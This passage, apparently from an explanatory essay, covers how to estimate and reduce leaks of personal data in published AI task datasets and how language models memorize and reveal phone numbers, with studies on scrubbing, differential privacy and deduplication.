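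- Estimated total = (A's finds × B's finds)/(finds in common) = 16 × 15/12 = 20
- Estimated number that both missed = (found only by A × found only by B)/(finds in common) = 4 × 3/12 = 1

The numbers are so small that a slight change in the overlap would alter the estimate. If the two lists had shared 10 records instead of 12, the estimate would have been three missed records instead of one.

Correlated errors cause a more serious problem. If both reviewers find the easy records and miss the hard ones, their lists overlap a great deal and make both reviewers look more thorough than they are. The million-record example shows how far off the estimate can be when the filter and a reviewer who reads everything serve as the two lists:

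| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found by both | 15,200 | 15,723 |
| Found only by the filter | 3,800 | 3,277 |
| Found only by the reviewer | 800 | 277 |
| Estimated number that both missed | 200 | 58 |
| True number that both missed | 200 | 723 |

The estimate falls from 200 to 58 while the true number more than triples. So when errors are positively correlated, capture–recapture gives only a lower bound on what remains.

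*SIExBench* offers a test of this, with three passes of one model as the lists. All three passes flagged 177 of the 210 confirmed flaws, two passes flagged 22, and only one pass flagged the other 11. On average, a pass found 93% of the confirmed flaws. If the passes had been independent, the chance of all three missing a given flaw would have been about 0.07³ = 0.03%, so together they should have missed almost none.

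Zhang and colleagues read 600 of the 27,634 pairs that all three passes had rejected and found one flaw. That rate implies about 46 missed flaws among all the rejected pairs, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 260. At the central estimate, a single pass has a recall of 76% and all three together have 82%. Three independent passes would have reached almost 99%. The estimate depends on a single find, but even the lower end of the interval is far more missed flaws than independence predicts. Repeating the same prompt with the same model therefore added much less than independent passes would have. Different models might do better, though they can miss the same flaws if they learned from similar data.

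A clean audit has a similar weakness if only one person reads most of the records. *Balancing Privacy Protection and Reproducible Entity Extraction in Real-World Data* reports that two auditors examined 400 de-identified Japanese medical narratives and found no apparent direct identifiers. The auditors overlapped on only about 30 narratives, too few to estimate how often either one misses an identifier. By the rule of three, up to 0.75% of such narratives could still contain one. If an auditor misses one in five, the limit rises to 3/(400 × 0.8) ≈ 0.94%. The paper acknowledges that identifiers may remain outside the sample and describes a plan to combine sampling with automated checks before any release.

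### A protocol for 500 tasks

A hypothetical company wants to publish 500 tasks, each with about 40 records and 6,000 words. Of the 20,000 records, 400 are sensitive, and the filter misses 20 of them. The following protocol combines the measures above.

1. The person who built each task removes every file and stretch of log that a solver doesn't need.
2. Separate detectors search for personal data, secrets and hazardous knowledge at low thresholds. One flag is enough to remove or mask an item.
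3. A coordinator then hides 100 invented names, numbers and keys, in varied formats, in the reviewers' copies and keeps a list of them.
4. Reviewer A reads every original task without the filter's marks. Reviewer B reads the filtered version, looks for leftovers and checks that the task still makes sense. Neither sees the other's notes.
5. A flag from either reviewer removes or masks the item. To restore something that the filter or a reviewer flagged, two people must each agree and write down a reason.
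6. Specialists read the tasks that involve biology, chemistry or computer security, and a sample of the others.
7. A program lists the names, places and unusual details that appear in more than one task, and someone reads those tasks together.
8. The coordinator removes the planted items and runs the detectors again. Someone who hasn't seen the originals tries to solve the edited tasks.
9. A third reader examines 100 finished tasks, chosen at random.

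At 18,000 words an hour, each full reading takes 167 hours and the final audit takes 33. The readings and the audit together would take one person about nine weeks, not counting the specialists' time or the repairs.

Reviewer A must be legally allowed to see the raw data. About one record in 50 is sensitive in A's text, compared with about one in 1,000 in B's filtered version. A is therefore less likely to stop expecting to find anything, and can't be influenced by the filter's marks. The planted items give B more to find, and a reward could also help. Neamatullah and colleagues had 14 people search filtered notes for anything the filter had missed, and offered money to whoever found the most.

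Requiring two reviewers to agree before restoring a flagged record prevents much of the recall loss that reviewers can cause. The filter flags 380 sensitive records. If one reviewer with a 20% miss rate could clear them alone, about 76 would return to the dataset. If two such reviewers must agree, about 15 would return if their errors are independent, or about 33 if their errors have a correlation of 0.3.

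Planted items also correct the main weakness of capture–recapture, because the coordinator knows which ones both reviewers missed. Suppose A misses 20 of the 100 planted items, B misses 25, and both miss the same 11. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to miss only five, so their misses are correlated, at about 0.35. Together they found 89% of the planted items. If they also found 19 real leftovers, the likely total is 19/0.89 ≈ 21, which leaves about two undiscovered, where capture–recapture alone suggested one. This estimate holds only if the planted items are as hard to spot as the real leftovers, so the coordinator should model them on misses from earlier projects.

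If the third reader finds no leaks in the 100 finished tasks, up to 3% of all tasks, or 15 of the 500, could still contain one by the rule of three. If the reader overlooks one leaking task in five, that limit rises to about 19. If the reader does find a leak, the company should search all 500 tasks for leaks of the same kind and then audit a fresh sample. It should publish the results of both audits, because a company that keeps drawing samples will eventually draw a clean one even if leaks remain.

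## What a missed record can do after training, and what else limits the harm

Even after two reviews and an audit, a few tasks may still leak. Suppose one of them contains the dental clinic's booking log, with this line intact:

> Marta Olin of Easthaven asked us to ring 555-0142 about invoice 555-0199.

The phone number is now exposed to anyone who downloads the task, and a model trained on it may repeat the number to others.

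### How a model comes to repeat a number

During training, a program adjusts the model's parameters to make each correct next token more likely. If a log entry contains "asked us to ring 555-0142", training makes those digits more likely to follow those words. A single adjustment is tiny, and later training on other text can undo it. But if the line recurs in hundreds of log entries, the adjustments add up until the model has memorized the number and completes the line with the right digits.

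Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that models reproduce more of their training text when the model is larger, the text is repeated more often or the prompt is longer. All three relationships are log-linear, so each doubling of a given factor adds roughly the same amount of reproduced text.

One test for memorization is to give the model the exact words that came before the number in training and see what it writes next. An outsider rarely has those words, so a more realistic test sends thousands of generic prompts and searches the replies for real numbers.

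*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* tested whether models would reproduce 483 email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers from the Pile, a public training corpus, when prompted with up to 80 tokens of the exact text that preceded each one. Pythia-6.9b, which has 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, and Pythia-160m, which has 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. The published percentages imply that the larger model reproduced 42 of 214 email addresses (about 20%) but only 6 of 142 phone numbers (about 4%).

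A correct answer doesn't prove that the model remembered anything. Suppose the prompt is an excerpt from the log that includes Marta Olin's fax number, 555-0143, and ends just before her phone number. A model that had never seen the log could get the phone number right by copying the fax number and guessing the last digit. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measure such cues by the longest run of characters that the prompt shares with the answer, divided by the answer's length. Here the shared run is 555014, so the overlap is 6/7 ≈ 0.86.

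Luo and colleagues tested three older models in 32 languages. Given the 100 preceding tokens, the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. The average overlap between the prompt and the phone number was 0.85 for the numbers it got right and 0.18 for the others. When the researchers left out prompts with high overlap, almost no correct answers remained. With enough of a cue in the prompt, the models could even complete details that weren't in their training data.

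The two studies suggest that 13.6% overstates how much Pythia-6.9b had memorized. They don't establish by how much, because the parroting study didn't control for cues and the two studies used different models and data. Filtering out Marta Olin's record prevents a model from memorizing her number, but the model could still guess it when a prompt supplies most of the digits.

Cues can't explain all the leakage, though. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) sent seven older models prompts that contained little or no personal data, such as an email header with every field blank. All seven had trained on emails from the energy company Enron, so the researchers could check the replies against the real data. Across 63 runs of 5,000 prompts, the models revealed 1,091 real phone numbers.

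| Times the number appeared in training | Phone numbers in the data | Share revealed in at least one run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 564 | 1.4% |
| 2–3 | 8,566 | 1.6% |
| 4–5 | 4,323 | 1.5% |
| 6–13 | 8,238 | 3.0% |
| 14–45 | 4,146 | 6.4% |
| 46 or more | 1,425 | 26.3% |

A phone number recurs when it is in an email signature that every reply quotes. Some of the matches may be lucky guesses, since phone numbers at one company often share their first digits. Guessing could explain why the rate hardly changes between one appearance and five, but it probably doesn't explain the last row.

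Larger models also revealed more real phone numbers. With the blank header, Pythia-160M revealed an average of 15 per run and Pythia-1.4B revealed 90. But most of the phone numbers that models write are invented. With another set of prompts, GPT-Neo-1.3B wrote 939 different phone numbers per run, of which only 15 were real, and someone without the training data couldn't have told which.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of repetition more directly, by inserting texts into training data between 0 and 256 times. Its 8-billion-parameter models memorized texts after fewer repetitions than its 1-billion-parameter models. Training on five times as much other text weakened the effect of repetition. The finished model had forgotten texts inserted only in the first quarter of training, but texts inserted in the last quarter were easier to extract than those spread throughout.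 If Marta Olin's number appears once, early in training on a huge corpus, a model will probably not repeat it.

### Training on scrubbed text

A filter that removes most phone numbers from the training data should leave a model with fewer to repeat. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned on human-rights court cases. It compared scrubbing, which masks detected personal details, with differential privacy, which adds noise during training.

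| Measure | No protection | Scrubbing | Differential privacy | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal details extracted | 23% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Masked detail picked correctly from 100 candidates | 70% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| Detecting whether a sentence was in the training data (0.5 is chance) | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Perplexity, or error in predicting new text (lower is better) | 9 | 16 | 14 | 16 |

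The 0% for scrubbing is misleading because the same detector scrubbed the training text and searched the model's output for leaks. If it missed a name in the training text, it would probably miss it in the output too. Lukas and colleagues therefore call their measurements a lower bound and conclude that scrubbing can't fully prevent leakage. The scrubbed model also still revealed which sentences it had trained on.

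Removing one person's details can change what a model reveals about others. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on text containing email addresses, each of which appeared once. They extracted 57 addresses when the data included half of them and 283 when it included all of them, so doubling the number of addresses raised the leakage about fivefold. The addresses already in the data also leaked more after others were added, by a factor of up to about 7.5.

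That means removing many people's details may also protect those whom the filter missed. But removing only a few people's details can expose others. When Borkar and colleagues deleted every address they had extracted and fine-tuned the model again, the same prompts revealed new ones. They needed four rounds of deletion before those prompts revealed no more. The new addresses had been close to being extracted from the start. Models fine-tuned again on the unchanged data revealed fewer additional addresses, so random variation doesn't explain the effect.

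The team also found that forgetting isn't always permanent. Some addresses that the model didn't output soon after training on them could be extracted after it later trained on text with similar names. The team identified 177 such cases, and removing the overlapping text prevented all but 10. A developer who places risky data early in training, the approach the *Hubble* results suggest, therefore needs to test the model again after any later fine-tuning.

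### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a model, whether or not a detector recognizes the record as sensitive. A training procedure *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes *S*:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

*D* is the dataset with Marta Olin's record, and *D′* is the same dataset without it. *S* could be the outcome that someone asks the trained model for her number and gets 555-0142. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection.

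Suppose a model trained without a person's record would have a 1 in 10 million chance of producing the seven-digit number in it, the same as guessing at random. If the model is trained with differential privacy at ε = 2, then e^ε ≈ 7.4, so including the record can raise that probability to at most about 7.4 in 10 million, plus δ. At ε = 8, the value Lukas and colleagues used, e^ε ≈ 2,981 and the limit rises to about 1 in 3,400, plus δ.

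The usual method, DP-SGD, calculates the adjustment that each record would make to the model and shrinks any that exceeds a fixed size. It then adds random noise to the combined adjustment. This protects details that no filter would look for, such as Nadia Brook's job at the lighthouse. The dataset is unchanged, so anyone with a copy can still read those details.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If a person's number appears in *k* records, removing all of them takes *k* steps, and each step multiplies the limit by e^ε. With ε = 2 and a δ small enough to ignore:

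| Records containing the number | Combined ε | Highest possible chance of producing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 3 | 6 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 in 450 |
| 7 | 14 | 1 in 8 |
| 9 | 18 | No limit |

These are worst cases, and the real chance may be far lower. But a developer can't guarantee a lower chance without grouping all the records about one person, which is rarely possible with web text. Grouping records by author doesn't help if five colleagues each mention the same patient's diagnosis. Lukas and colleagues point out that differential privacy protects the people who contributed the data, who may not be the people the data describes.

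*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion parameters that used differential privacy throughout its initial training, with ε of at most 2. The guarantee applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens. A document could appear in the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as separate. But when the team gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, they detected no memorization, although every earlier Gemma model they tested showed some.

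The main drawback is a less capable model. Sinha and colleagues judge VaultGemma to be about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11%, while an ordinary Gemma model of the same size scored 40%.

Differential privacy can also make models less truthful. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-J 6B on Wikipedia articles newer than its original training data, having it write articles on the same topics, and checking its statements against the originals. On AI topics, 37.7% of the statements were correct without differential privacy, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The model scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 it had apparently learned almost nothing from the articles. It made false statements instead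 of leaving out what it hadn't learned. Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact has to recur several times before such a model picks it up, so differential privacy can keep a model from learning a rare fact about malaria treatment just as it keeps it from learning a patient's phone number.

### Noise aimed by a detector

Only a few words in most records are sensitive, so Yu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Token-Weighted Differential Privacy for LLMs*, try to concentrate the protection on those words. Their cheapest private version works as follows:

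1. A detector marks words that may be private. The broadest setting includes names, dates, pronouns and verbs.
2. The model trains without noise on a copy of the text with those words masked.
3. In a short final stage, it trains with noise on the full text. The marked words and some very common ones count fully, while the others count about a fifth as much.

The final stage limits the size of each record's whole adjustment and adds noise to it as usual, so its formal guarantee holds even if the detector is wrong. But that guarantee doesn't cover the earlier stage. If the detector misses 555-0142, the model will have trained on the number without noise before the final stage begins.

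To catch the detector's errors, people and GPT-4o both check the same 1% of sentences in each pass through the data, half of them marked as sensitive and half unmarked. Their corrections go into lists that the detector uses in the next pass, which helps with recurring mistakes. An isolated miss will probably go unnoticed. If half of all sentences are unmarked, each unmarked sentence has a 1% chance of being checked in each pass, or about 5% over five passes.

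Yu and colleagues tested the method by planting the invented sentence "My ID is 341752" in the training data ten times. They scored how highly the model ranked that number among a million possibilities, on a scale where 19.9 means first place. The method scored 2.21, close to the 2.80 of an earlier private method that used roughly 15 times as much computation. But they assumed that the detector had marked the planted number, so the score doesn't show how well the method protects a number that the detector misses.

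### What helps once a record has slipped through

Other safeguards limit how many people see a missed record or how strongly a model learns it.

| Measure | Effect on the dataset | Effect on models | Once others have copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deduplication | Leaves one readable copy | Makes memorization less likely if done before training | Can't change their copies |
| Gated access | Limits who can read the record | Limits who can train on it | Fails for copies outside the publisher's control |
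| Withheld tasks | Keeps the record from the public | Keeps it out of other developers' training data | Fails for any task that has leaked |
| Takedown request | Removes the record from the publisher's copy | Doesn't change existing models | Fails unless every holder cooperates |
| Retraining | Doesn't change the dataset | Produces a new model without the record | Can't replace old models that people have downloaded |

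Deduplication could prevent much of the memorization. If every phone number in the Enron data had leaked at the rate of those that appeared once, Makhlouf and colleagues would have recovered about 390 from the models instead of 1,091. The same calculation for email addresses gives about 144 instead of 1,843. These estimates are rough because only eight of the recovered phone numbers and three of the recovered email addresses had appeared once.

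Ordinary deduplication removes repeated documents or passages, but it would miss a phone number that appears in 50 different emails. Wei and colleagues found that a model could still reveal personal details after training on varied paraphrases of a biography instead of exact copies. A developer would therefore need to count how often each identifier appears across the corpus and mask the frequent ones.

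Gated access works best if the data never leaves the publisher's servers. The clinic could let approved researchers run their programs there and take away only the results. Keeping a model on a company's servers offers less protection against extraction, since Makhlouf and colleagues needed only ordinary prompts to extract data. The company can still block a known phone number in the model's replies. Anyone with the model's weights can run it without that block, and can also retrain it on hazardous knowledge that a filter removed.

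Withholding a task protects both the people described in it and its value as a test. Wei and colleagues inserted test sets into training data, and for three of them a single copy raised a model's accuracy on the copied questions. But outsiders cannot check a withheld task for leaks, and its owner still has to trust any contractor or outside evaluator who receives it.

After a takedown request, perhaps made through a reporting form like compar:IA's, the publisher can also ask known users to delete the record from their copies, but it can't contact people who downloaded the dataset anonymously. A password in the same log would be easier to handle, because the clinic could revoke it.

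Retraining without the record is the most reliable way to remove its influence from a model, but the developer must first find every copy, including any in derived datasets. Because retraining is expensive, a developer may collect removal requests and handle them in batches, which leaves the old model in use until the next batch. Given the results from Borkar and colleagues, the developer should also test the new model for other people's details, not only the removed ones.
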